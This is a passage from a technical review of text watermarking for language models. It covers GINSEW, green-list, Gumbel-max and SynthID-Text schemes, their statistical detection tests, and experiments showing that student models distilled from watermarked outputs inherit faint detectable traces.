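Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, took up the periodic mark that Charette and colleagues had used for images. They applied it to models that classify text, for example as a positive or negative review, or that label each word in a sentence. Distillation-resistant watermarking works as follows:

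1. The key assigns a random number to every token in the vocabulary. The software looks up one token of the input (the second token, when it classifies a sentence) and converts its number into a position $g(x)$ between 0 and 1.
2. It computes the height of a wave at that position, $z(x)=\cos(f_w\,g(x))$, where $f_w$ is a secret frequency.
3. It changes the probability $p$ of one target class to

$$\tilde p=\frac{p+\varepsilon(1+z(x))}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

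and adjusts the other classes so that the total is still 1. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the mark.

In the main experiments, $f_w$ was 16, which gives about two and a half cycles, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.2. A probability of 70% then becomes 79% at the top of the wave and 50% at the bottom. To limit the damage, the software marks only a share $\tau$ of inputs, which was half in these experiments.

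The tester sends the suspect many inputs and records the probability of the target class at each position $g(x)$. A Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy for finding cycles in unevenly spaced data, then estimates how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. If $P(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$, the test score is the average power in a narrow band of width $\delta$ around $f_w$, divided by the average at all other frequencies up to a maximum $F$:

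$$P_{\text{snr}}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{\delta}\displaystyle\int_{f_w-\delta/2}^{f_w+\delta/2}P(f)\,df}{\dfrac{1}{F-\delta}\left[\displaystyle\int_{0}^{f_w-\delta/2}P(f)\,df+\int_{f_w+\delta/2}^{F}P(f)\,df\right]}$$

For each of four tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared 10 copies with 20 models not trained on marked outputs. Every copy scored above 16, and every other model scored below 5. In one trial, the test worked on inputs the copier had never sent, so the tester may not need the copier's queries. The owner can also give each customer a different key, which would show whose account supplied the data.

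The cost depends on what the API returns. If customers take the most probable class, the mark can change the answer only when a two-class model's original probability was within $\varepsilon$ of 50%, here between 30% and 70%. For such models Zhao and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are well calibrated, the expected loss of accuracy is at most

$$\tau\,(0.5+\varepsilon)\,P(0.5-\varepsilon\le p\le 0.5+\varepsilon)$$

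If 5% of inputs fall in that range, this is 1.75 percentage points. On movie reviews the actual loss was 0.3 points.

However, a copier who receives probabilities can erase the mark by keeping only the most probable class. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend returning a single label drawn at random from the marked probabilities. This preserves the wave on average, but it lowered accuracy on movie reviews from 92.8% to 88.4%. Even when the model is 99% sure of a label, the formula can make the returned label wrong 29% of the time. Such errors are a serious drawback for honest customers, although accuracy on the other three tasks fell by only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

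### GINSEW: a wave in the next word

The following year, Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, extended the wave to text generators. Their method, GINSEW, randomly divides the vocabulary into two equal groups. At each step it adds up the probabilities of the tokens in group 1, giving $Q_1$, and in group 2, giving $Q_2$. It then changes the totals to

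$$\tilde Q_1=\frac{Q_1+\varepsilon(1+z(x))}{1+2\varepsilon},\qquad \tilde Q_2=\frac{Q_2+\varepsilon(1-z(x))}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

and rescales the tokens in each group to match. The height of the wave again depends on the second token of the input, so it stays the same for the whole answer.

For example, a model might continue "She poured the" with "tea" (60%), "coffee" (30%) or "milk" (10%), where only "tea" is in group 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the probabilities at the top of the wave are 71% for "tea", 21% for "coffee" and 7% for "milk". At the bottom, they are 43% for both "tea" and "coffee" and 14% for "milk". A student trained on many such answers learns to prefer group 1 after some inputs and group 2 after others. The tester plots the student's group 1 probabilities against $g(x)$ and looks for the wave as before.

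Zhao and colleagues compared GINSEW with both synonym methods on German–English translation and on writing the last sentence of a short story. For each method and task, they ranked 20 copies and 30 innocent models by test score. The table gives the mean average precision of these rankings, which is 100% if every copy ranks above every innocent model and about 44% if the order is random. They also repeated the test after replacing words in the models' answers with random synonyms.

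| Method | Translation quality (BLEU) | Translation, detection | After random synonyms | Stories, detection | After random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical watermark | 33.9 | 100% | 63.1% | 100% | 59.6% |
| CATER | 33.8 | 76.4% | 68.5% | 83.2% | 64.2% |
| GINSEW | 34.2 | 100% | 87.7% | 100% | 93.2% |

Without a mark, BLEU was 34.6. Replacing words with random synonyms lowered it by a little over a point for each method. A copier can therefore badly weaken both synonym marks with a modest loss of quality, without knowing which words carry them. GINSEW's mark was weakened less because its groups include every token, and many tokens have no synonym.

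The wave reduces quality only slightly, but this depends on how the software picks tokens. The main experiments used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence instead of drawing tokens at random. If a token has a probability of 99%, the bottom of the wave can reduce it to 71%. Beam search would normally still choose that token, but a chatbot that draws tokens at random would pick one from the other group 29% of the time. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would reduce quality less, but the wave was hard to detect when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.1.

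The wave was weaker in smaller students. A student with two layers in each half of its network, instead of six, scored 33.2 BLEU, only a point below the larger one, but the detection score fell from 100% to 64% for translation and 54% for stories. This result casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that a student without the signature would be noticeably worse than its teacher.

GINSEW also needed about half of the student's training data to be marked, which is a problem if the copier uses several teachers. A copier who sees only text can't average the teachers' probabilities, as in ensemble distillation, but can mix their answers. If four providers supplied equal shares, only a quarter of the data would carry each provider's wave. Neither of the two wave papers tested copying from several teachers on text.

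The choice of input token may also cause trouble with chatbots. In the 2022 experiments, marking words such as "the" and "a" worked poorly because there were too few different tokens to trace out a wave. Many chatbot requests start with the same few phrases, such as "Can you" or "Write a", so the second token might vary too little.

Finally, the tester needs many inputs, and nearly all of these results also required the student's token probabilities. A tester who has only text can instead record whether each token belongs to group 1. Zhao and colleagues tried this on one translation student and got a score of 8.35, compared with about 18 or more from probabilities.

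### What a score of 5 means

Researchers still use these methods for comparison. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests its own mark against the lexical watermark with $M=2$ and GINSEW with $\varepsilon=0.2$. But GINSEW's score is not a p-value. Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 because it separated their copies from their innocent models, and they describe the false positive rate as 0 when the ranking is perfect. Thirty innocent models are too few to establish that rate, since a test that wrongly flags 9% of innocent models would still flag none of 30 about 6% of the time. Those 30 were also trained on the same task's data, so they are weak evidence about a model that another company built from different text.

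A tester could get a proper p-value by keeping the suspect's answers fixed and recomputing the score with, say, 9,999 random keys. If the suspect never learned from marked outputs, the real key is no different from the random ones and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring highest. Zhao and colleagues tried a wrong key on a copy and found no peak, but they used this to show that the mark was secret. The calibrated tests that Sander and colleagues developed in 2024 also treat the key as random. The same approach would correct the lexical watermark's false alarms, but ten pairs of synonyms allow only 1,024 sets of choices, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.001.

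## 2022–2024: watermarks that use a secret key to choose among likely words

GINSEW favours one half of the vocabulary throughout an answer, depending on one token of the prompt. From 2022, researchers designed watermarks that change the favoured words at every step. They mainly wanted to recognize text written by chatbots, for instance in student essays or propaganda, and gave less thought to detecting copied models. But AI providers later adopted these watermarks, and most research on how student models inherit watermarks uses them.

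Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the design that these watermarks share:

1. The software combines the last few tokens (the watermark window) with the secret key in a hash function, which gives a seed.
2. The seed determines a pseudorandom number for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same window and key always give the same numbers.
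3. The software uses the numbers to influence its choice of the next token.
4. To test a passage, the tester moves the window along it, recomputes the numbers and checks whether the tokens in the passage have unusually high ones.

The last step needs only the passage and the key, not the prompt or the model. The watermarks differ mainly in step 3. In the examples below, a model again continues "She poured the" with "tea" (60%), "coffee" (30%) or "milk" (10%).

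### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the pseudorandom numbers to put a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a green list $G$ and the rest on a red list $R$. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its probability by $e^\delta$ before rescaling:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{\delta}p_k}{\sum_{i\in R}p_i+e^{\delta}\sum_{i\in G}p_i}\ \text{ for green tokens,}\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_{i\in R}p_i+e^{\delta}\sum_{i\in G}p_i}\ \text{ for red ones}$$

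With $\delta=2$, $e^\delta$ is about 7.4. If only "coffee" is green, its probability rises from 30% to 76%, while "tea" falls to 21% and "milk" to 3%. After a different window, "tea" might be green instead.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered banning red tokens altogether, but then the model often couldn't write "Obama" after "Barack". The softer rule hardly affects such cases. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, while every alternative is green, the rule lowers its probability only to 99.3%.

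### Gumbel-max

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, devised a different rule while working at OpenAI. As Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, the software can replace the random draw with a pseudorandom one and leave the model's probabilities alone. Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Each token $i$ gets a pseudorandom number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest

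$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose the numbers are 0.5 for "tea", 0.8 for "coffee" and 0.9 for "milk". The results are $0.5^{1/0.6}\approx0.32$, $0.8^{1/0.3}\approx0.48$ and $0.9^{1/0.1}\approx0.35$, so the software writes "coffee". "Milk" had the highest number but wasn't chosen, because an unlikely token needs a number very close to 1.

Over many keys, the rule picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. *TextSeal* gives a short proof. Picking the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is the same as picking the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. If $r_i$ is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_i$. Among several such events, the chance that event $i$ happens first is its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$ because the probabilities sum to 1. The rule is a version of a standard sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick, hence the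 name.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. The key and window determine a string of pseudorandom bits for each token, one for each round of a knockout tournament. The software samples candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a candidate whose bit is 1 beats one whose bit is 0, and ties are broken at random.

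Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, gives an example with three rounds. The model is choosing a word for cold weather, and the bits are 101 for "gray", 010 for "overcast", 001 for "gloomy" and 100 for "cloudy". The software draws eight candidates, some of them the same word:

- Round 1 uses the first bit. "Cloudy" ties with "gray" and goes through by chance, "gray" beats "overcast", "overcast" gets past "gloomy" on another tie, and "gray" meets itself.
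- Round 2 uses the second bit. "Gray" gets past "cloudy" on a tie, and "overcast" beats "gray".
- In the final, "gray" beats "overcast" on the third bit, so the model writes "gray".

Dathathri and colleagues usually use 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates. The software can instead calculate each round's effect on the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula. If token $w$ has probability $p_w$ and bit $g_w$, and $r$ is the total probability of the tokens whose bit is 1, one round changes $p_w$ to

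$$p_w' = p_w\,(1+g_w-r)$$

If only "coffee" has a 1, then $r=0.3$, and the probabilities become 42% for "tea", 51% for "coffee" and 7% for "milk". The next round applies new bits to these probabilities. Later rounds add less evidence, because by then one token often has most of the probability.

### Testing a passage

For the green list, the tester counts the green tokens $|s|_G$ among the $T$ tokens of the passage and computes how many standard deviations the count is above its expected value:

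$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The null hypothesis is that whoever wrote the passage did not know the lists. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, when only 9 would be expected by chance because $\gamma$ is 0.25. They report a p-value of $6\times10^{-14}$, using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for so short a text. The exact binomial formula, which Sander and colleagues use, gives about $5\times10^{-11}$. The passage is clearly marked either way, but an error of nearly a factor of a thousand could matter to a tester who screens millions of texts.

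In a larger test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$. Each passage had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of the passages exceeded $z=4$, a threshold with a nominal false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With $\delta=1$, the share of passages above the threshold fell to 77%.

For Gumbel-max, the tester adds up $-\ln(1-r_t)$ over the passage, where $r_t$ is the number assigned to the token at position $t$. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text, and the sum follows a gamma distribution, which gives an exact p-value. For SynthID-Text, the tester can average the bits of all the tokens, which should give about one half in unmarked text. *TextSeal* checked tests of this kind on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rates matched the calculated ones down to about 1 in 10,000. This is far better evidence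 than the 30 innocent models on which GINSEW based its threshold, though it concerns passages rather than models.

Papers disagree about which watermark is easiest to detect. Dathathri and colleagues at Google found SynthID-Text more detectable than Gumbel-max, especially at low temperatures. *TextSeal* reports that Meta's version of Gumbel-max clearly outperforms SynthID-Text. The detectors probably explain part of the disagreement. Google's researchers used one trained on examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Meta's researchers rejected such detectors because they don't guarantee a false positive rate, and could not reproduce Google's results with one.

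A single passage is too short to detect a weak trace of the watermark in a student's output. In 200 tokens, the teacher's 159.5 green tokens give $z=8.4$, but a student that picks green tokens 51% of the time would average 102, which gives $z=0.3$. *TextSeal* tests for distillation by giving the student watermarked text from the teacher and scoring the token the student predicts as most likely at each position, rather than the tokens in the text.

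### What "distortion-free" promises

Researchers have used "distortion-free" for several different guarantees. Here it means what Dathathri and colleagues call single-token non-distortion. If $S(p,r)$ is the token that the software picks given probabilities $p$ and seed $r$, then for every $p$ and every token $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\Pr(S(p,r)=x)\big]=p_x$$

where the average is over all seeds, which amounts to averaging over keys. Aaronson's rule satisfies this, by the argument about waiting times. So does the tournament when candidates compete in pairs: $g_w$ and $r$ both average one half, so the factor $1+g_w-r$ averages 1.

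The green list does not satisfy this condition. Neither does a tournament in which three or more candidates compete in each match, though it gives a stronger mark. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) has the formula for these larger matches. The table applies these rules to "She poured the", assuming that each of the three possible next words has an even chance of being favoured.

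| Rule | "Coffee" under a key that favours only "coffee" | "Tea", averaged over keys | "Coffee", averaged over keys | "Milk", averaged over keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Green list, $\delta=2$ | 76% | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| One tournament round, pairs | 51% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One tournament round, threes | 66% | 58% | 31% | 11% |

The distorting rules make unlikely words more common on average, which is how they can lower the quality of the text.

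The distortion-free guarantee holds only on average over keys, though, and a provider normally uses one key for a long time. With that key, the watermark may make "coffee" too likely after "She poured the" in every conversation. A student model trained on the outputs can learn such biases.

It also doesn't guarantee that a whole answer has its original probability. If the same window recurs within an answer, so do the same pseudorandom numbers, and the model can get stuck repeating a phrase. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off whenever a window has already appeared in the answer. This provides a stronger guarantee, called single-sequence non-distortion, that every complete answer is as likely as it was without the watermark when averaged over keys.

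Even this does not ensure variety across answers. With Gumbel-max, a user who asks the same question twice under the same key gets the same answer word for word, because the rule is deterministic. The tournament keeps some randomness, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes repeated answers more alike. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that no watermark can fully preserve the model's distribution over several answers if keys recur. *TextSeal* restores some variety by choosing between two keys at random for each token. If it uses them equally often, the tester needs twice as many tokens to get equally strong evidence.

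### Why code and facts carry little signal

How much a watermark can influence each token depends on the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A list of the first 200 prime numbers, Aaronson's example, has almost no entropy. Code often has little too, since the start of a standard loop largely determines the rest. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a watermarked model continued a sports interview by reproducing the original article nearly word for word, and the passage scored $z=-1.1$.

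With Gumbel-max, a watermarked token to which the model gave probability $p$ adds, on average, the harmonic number $H_{1/p}$ to the score, where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. A token with probability 1 adds an average of 1, the same as a token in unmarked text. A choice between two equally likely tokens adds an average of 1.5, and a choice among ten adds 2.9.

If every token is a choice between two equally likely options, the expected score reaches a p-value of $10^{-5}$ after about 95 tokens. If only one token in ten is such a choice and the rest are certain, it takes about 7,500 tokens. This roughly matches Aaronson's theorem that the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy.

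A tester who knew which tokens were real choices could ignore the others and would need only about 950 tokens in the second case. *TextSeal* approximates this by running a small model over the passage to estimate the entropy at each position and giving more weight to positions where it is high. In one experiment, this lowered the median p-value from $10^{-4.8}$ to $10^{-6.2}$. Using the large model that wrote the text lowered it to $10^{-8.2}$.

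Low temperatures reduce entropy, and so does some of the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Entropy also tends to be lower in larger models. A copier who collects mostly code or arithmetic from a strong model may therefore get a lot of useful training data with little watermark in it.

### How long the window should be

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a window of one token in their main experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gives only 50,000 green lists. The list that follows a common word such as "the" applies many times on every page, often enough for a student to learn it. An outsider can learn it too, by collecting the teacher's answers and counting which words follow "the" more often than expected.

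A window of four tokens allows about $6\times10^{18}$ lists. Most windows in the training data occur only a few times, so the lists are much harder to decode and much harder for a student to learn. Long windows are also more fragile. With a window of five, changing one word changes the lists for the next five tokens, and on average half of the green tokens among them become red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three tokens for their simple rule. Aaronson and Dathathri both settled on four, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) also recommends four as a default.

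These choices suit a provider that wants to recognize lightly edited passages and keep its key secret, but one that wants student models to learn the watermark has a reason to prefer a shorter window.

The same conflict affects another defence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest picking one of many keys at random for each answer and arranging the lists so that every word is green under half of the keys. An outsider who pools many answers then finds no bias to decode, but a student model trained on those answers would probably learn little bias either.

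## 2024: fine-tuned language models inherit text watermarks

In 2024 Sander and colleagues tested whether students inherit the green list and Gumbel-max watermarks. In their scenario, the provider marks its text for ordinary reasons and reuses the key if it later suspects that someone has copied its model. They found that students inherit the watermark, but usually so faintly that detecting it takes special tests and a lot of text.

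### Looking in the right places

Running the ordinary detector on text collected from the suspect model works poorly, because a student can learn green lists only for windows that occurred in its marked training data. The hash function makes the green lists of different windows unrelated, so learning to choose "coffee" more often after "poured the" doesn't teach the student which words are green after "drank the".

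The models in these experiments have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about a billion possible two-token windows. Fourteen million tokens of training text can contain at most 1.4% of them. Common windows recur often in real text, so the training text covers a much larger share of the windows in the student's later output. Still, many of the student's tokens follow windows that were absent from the watermarked training text. Those tokens are green no more often than chance, so they weaken the watermark signal.

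With open-model access, the tester can avoid much of this dilution. Sander and colleagues call their method "reading mode":

1. The tester takes text that the teacher wrote with the watermark on. If the tester has the outputs the copier collected, it uses those. Otherwise it generates new text of the kind the copier probably wanted, such as English questions and answers.
2. The tester runs this text through the student and records which token the student predicts at each position. The student doesn't write anything, since each prediction follows the teacher's words.
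3. For each position, the tester uses the teacher's last few tokens as the watermark window, works out the green list, and checks whether the student's prediction is on it.
4. The tester counts the green predictions and compares the total with chance.

Suppose the teacher wrote "She poured the coffee" because "coffee" was green. After "She poured the", a model not trained on the teacher's text would predict "tea". A student trained on enough watermarked text may predict "coffee" instead, which adds one to the count. New text from the teacher also works because it shares many windows with the student's training text.

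The p-value is the same binomial sum as in the coin-toss example, with the green share of the vocabulary, $\gamma$, in place of one half.

With closed-model access, the tester can only ask the student questions and score its answers. Sander and colleagues used questions the teacher had generated, because a student trained on a question may reproduce part of the watermarked answer. They also scored only tokens whose watermark window appeared in a large collection of the teacher's watermarked text.

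This filter helped most when the tester had the copier's data. With 1% of the training data marked, 75,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of $10^{-12}$ with the filter and $10^{-8}$ without it. In another experiment, the tester did not have the copier's data, 10% of the training data was marked, and the prompts carried no watermark. There the filter improved the average only from $10^{-4.7}$ to $10^{-5.2}$. In October 2026, *Watermark Basins* still reported no other known method for its setting, in which the tester has only a suspect's answers.

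### How 0.2 percentage points become evidence

Both tests need far more text than an ordinary detector does. Suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a student picks green tokens 25.2% of the time instead of 25%. Over $N$ tokens, the expected surplus in standard deviations is

$$z=\frac{0.252N-0.25N}{\sqrt{N\times0.25\times0.75}}\approx0.0046\sqrt{N}$$

Over 10,000 tokens, $z$ is about 0.5, and a model not trained on watermarked text would score at least that high about a third of the time. Over a million tokens, $z$ is about 4.6, which such a model would reach about twice in a million tests. The expected surplus reaches a p-value of $10^{-5}$ at about 850,000 tokens.

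A large sample also makes small biases statistically significant. If something other than training on watermarked text raises a model's green rate to 25.2%, a test on a million tokens will falsely indicate that the model was trained on such text.

### Repetition and false accusations

Repetition is one cause of such errors, as it was for the 2011 translation watermark. A model that writes the same phrase 500 times gives only one independent observation, so Sander and colleagues score each combination of window and token once, as earlier detectors for passages did.

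That rule isn't enough when the tester prompts the suspect model with marked text. In an example from Sander and colleagues, a marked question asks the model to repeat a sentence. Any competent model will do so, and its answer will contain all the sentence's green tokens.

Reading mode has a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose the teacher's text contains "The weather is nice. The weather is nice." and "nice" is green after "weather is". At the second "weather is", an innocent model will predict "nice" because it has just read "weather is nice". The tester therefore has to score only the prediction at the first "weather is".

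So Sander and colleagues added a second rule. They skip any window that appeared in the question, if they have closed-model access, or earlier in the model's input, if they have open-model access. Without this rule, the closed-model test gave the extreme false alarms described earlier. Reading mode was less extreme, but its average p-value for a student with no marked training data was still far too low, at 0.053. The rule raised it to 0.46, close to the expected 0.5.

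Sander and colleagues repeated the open-model check on 24 sets of text, each with more than 1.5 million tokens, using eight versions of the two watermarks. The p-values averaged slightly below 0.5, which they think is because a little dependence remains between overlapping word sequences. These results are good evidence that the arithmetic is right. But every test used the same innocent student, because training many would have cost too much, so the results don't show how often the test would flag models that other companies built from other data.

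The provider's choice of key can also cause false alarms, as it probably did with the lexical watermark. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that a key may happen to favour some common phrases. This can raise the green rate of unmarked text from, say, 50% to 50.5%, even after the tester has removed all repetitions. In a test of 225,000 tokens, that shift would give an innocent model a $z$ of 4.7 and a p-value of about one in a million.

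Fernandez and colleagues dealt with this by trying 50 keys on unmarked text and keeping the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. They tested each key on 100 passages of 800 characters, or roughly 20,000 tokens. That is too few to reveal a shift of half a percentage point, but they then checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider that wants to use its watermark against copiers should run similar tests before marking any outputs, because it can't change the key in text that others have already collected.

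### The experiment

Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher. They showed it an instruction and three examples of tasks with answers, and had it write 20 more at a time. After removing unfinished answers and near-duplicates, they had 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, or about 14 million tokens. They watermarked this text using a green list with $\gamma=0.25$, $\delta=3$ and a window of two tokens, and also made a version without the watermark.

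The student was the 7-billion-parameter model of the older Llama-1 series, which had been trained on different data. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of it on equal amounts of data, in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The unmarked pairs also came from the teacher, so even the 0% student was distilled from the teacher. That student is a useful control because a test that detected distillation in general, rather than the watermark, would have flagged it.

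The watermark did little harm to the student models, so a copier would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. Their average score on four benchmarks was 15.8 with no marked data and 15.7 with only marked data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 33.6 and 31.0, but the student with half its data marked did best, at 35.0.

The table gives the main results. The tester scored 225,000 tokens with open-model access and generally 600,000 with closed-model access.

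| Access to the student | Tester holds the copier's data | Tester does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | $p<10^{-30}$ with 1% marked | $p<10^{-5}$ with 5% marked |
| Closed model | $p<10^{-10}$ with 1% marked | $p<10^{-5}$ with 10% marked |

The test gives much stronger evidence when the tester has access to the student's weights. When the tester did not have the copier's data and scored 250,000 tokens from a student trained on 10% marked data, the average p-value was $10^{-12}$ with open-model access and $10^{-3}$ with closed-model access. The closed-model test also takes around 10,000 queries. These need only about five hours on one GPU, but a company under suspicion might notice or block them.

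The size of the trace can be worked out from these p-values. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ means that the student picked green tokens about 25.4% of the time in the open-model test and a little over 25.2% of the time in the longer closed-model test. In a separate test of 10,000 predictions, a student trained only on watermarked text must have picked them about 30% of the time. Nearly half of the tokens in the teacher's own passages were green.

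Most of these figures are averages of the logarithm of the p-value over ten sets of test text, so a single test may give weaker evidence. All ten tests used the same student model, and Sander and colleagues did not measure how much the trace varies between training runs. They also say that 5% is not a universal threshold. In this experiment, it was 5,000 pairs, or about 700,000 watermarked tokens, in a small fine-tuning set, and the result depends on the watermark and the training method.

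### What the provider's logs add

In practice a provider may have logs that contain the copier's data along with a great many answers the copier never used. Sander and colleagues simulated this with 5% of the training data marked and open-model access. They varied $d$, the share of the tester's records that the student had really trained on:

| Share of records used in training ($d$) | Average p-value |
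|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10^{-5.8}$ |
| 1% | $10^{-6.5}$ |
| 5% | $10^{-16.0}$ |
| 10% | below $10^{-30}$ |

The first section's example, with 5,000 stolen answers among five million candidates, corresponds to the top row. Logs this broad are hardly more useful than new text from the teacher. But if the provider can use account records to narrow the candidates until one in twenty is a stolen answer, the evidence becomes overwhelming.

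At that point, however, the provider may not need a watermark. A model usually assigns higher probability to texts it trained on than to similar texts it has never seen, and membership inference uses this difference. Sander and colleagues tested for it without a watermark by comparing the probabilities the student assigned to the recorded answers and to new answers from the same teacher. With open-model access, this test reached a p-value below $10^{-5}$ whenever $d$ was above about 2%, and $10^{-30}$ when the tester held exactly the answers the student trained on. The test failed below 2%. The watermark is therefore mainly useful when the provider doesn't know which answers the copier used or can't see the student's probabilities.

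### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

The length of the watermark window matters most. To study its effect, Sander and colleagues had the teacher write continuations of Wikipedia articles using different watermarks, then trained students only on those continuations. The table compares the average p-values for a 100-token passage by the teacher and 30,000 tokens of the student's text, under closed-model access.

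| Window | Green list, passage | Green list, student | Gumbel-max, passage | Gumbel-max, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $10^{-8.6}$ | $10^{-43.7}$ | $10^{-7.7}$ | $10^{-47.2}$ |
| 2 tokens | $10^{-6.4}$ | $10^{-10.2}$ | $10^{-7.6}$ | $10^{-18.4}$ |
| 4 tokens | $10^{-6.7}$ | $10^{-1.4}$ | $10^{-7.1}$ | $10^{-2.8}$ |

All six watermarks are about equally easy to detect in a passage, but the student inherits much less of a watermark with a long window, because long windows rarely recur in the training data. When windows are long, the student's answers also contain fewer that it has seen before.

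This is a problem for providers that chose a window of four tokens, as Aaronson and Google DeepMind did. With the green list, even a student trained only on watermarked text gave weak evidence, a p-value of about 0.04. In a longer test, the p-value would fall below $10^{-14}$ if the student's bias held up over 600,000 tokens. But a real copier would probably mix the teacher's text with other data, which would reduce the bias.

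How the copier trains the student also affects detection. Sander and colleagues tested this in reading mode on 10,000 predictions, without access to the copier's data, using students trained only on marked text. Their standard settings gave a p-value of about $10^{-32}$. Multiplying the learning rate by ten, so that each training step changed the student more, lowered it to $10^{-58}$. One pass through the data gave $10^{-21}$, and four passes gave $10^{-35}$. In general, the more closely the student fits the data, the easier the trace is to find.

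Q-LoRA, a low-memory method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, gave a weaker result, a p-value of $10^{-11}$. That is still clear evidence, but the student was fine-tuned only on marked text. A copier who used Q-LoRA with a modest share of marked text might well go undetected in a test of this length.

Model size made little difference. Students with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave almost the same result, as did teachers with 13 and 65 billion. Size seems to matter more among very small models. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) simulated 30 participants who each trained a shared model on their own data while a server averaged their changes. Two of them used watermarked text. On web text, the p-value was 0.17 for a model with 70 million parameters, 0.001 for 160 million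 and $2\times10^{-8}$ for 410 million. On instructions and answers, the largest model reached $5\times10^{-24}$.

Huang and colleagues also tested a watermark that takes its random numbers from a fixed secret sequence instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. They found no trace of it in any of their models. They attribute this to the watermark being hard to detect, as it also is in ordinary passages. A student may also have little to learn when the favoured words don't depend on the words before them. Sander and colleagues had left out such watermarks because the tests are so slow. A p-value of $10^{-10}$ would require about ten billion simulations.

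The rest of the training data also affects detection, for reasons that are harder to explain. With 10% of the data marked, the average p-value was $10^{-15}$ when the other 90% was unmarked text from the same teacher, but $10^{-32}$ when people had written it. Sander and colleagues guess that human text shares fewer word sequences with the marked text and so interferes less with what the student learns from it. If they are right, their main results somewhat understate how detectable copying is when someone adds a little of the teacher's output to human data.

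It also helps to test in the right language. A student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but between $10^{-7.8}$ and $10^{-2.1}$ in four other languages. A tester who doesn't know what the copier collected can test several languages or subjects and combine the p-values by Fisher's method. For $m$ independent tests, the quantity

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i$$

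follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom if the model is innocent. One very strong result is enough to make the combination strong. In this case the combined p-value was still below $10^{-50}$.

Further training on other text weakens the trace without erasing it. For a student whose fine-tuning data was 10% watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human conversations raised the detection p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.

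A watermark can also carry a short message, such as a customer number. Sander and colleagues embedded messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits and read them back from the student's answers, using the copier's data. They recovered a larger share of the bits when more of the training data was marked and when the message was shorter. With enough marked data, a provider might learn which account the data came from.

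All these students were pretrained on other text before they were fine-tuned on watermarked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* that models trained from scratch can also inherit a watermark.

### Distilling a reasoning model

By 2026, copiers had good reason to want reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Traces are long, so they contain many words to watermark, but mathematical reasoning allows less choice of words than conversation does. *TextSeal* (May 2026) tests whether a student model inherits a watermark from reasoning traces.

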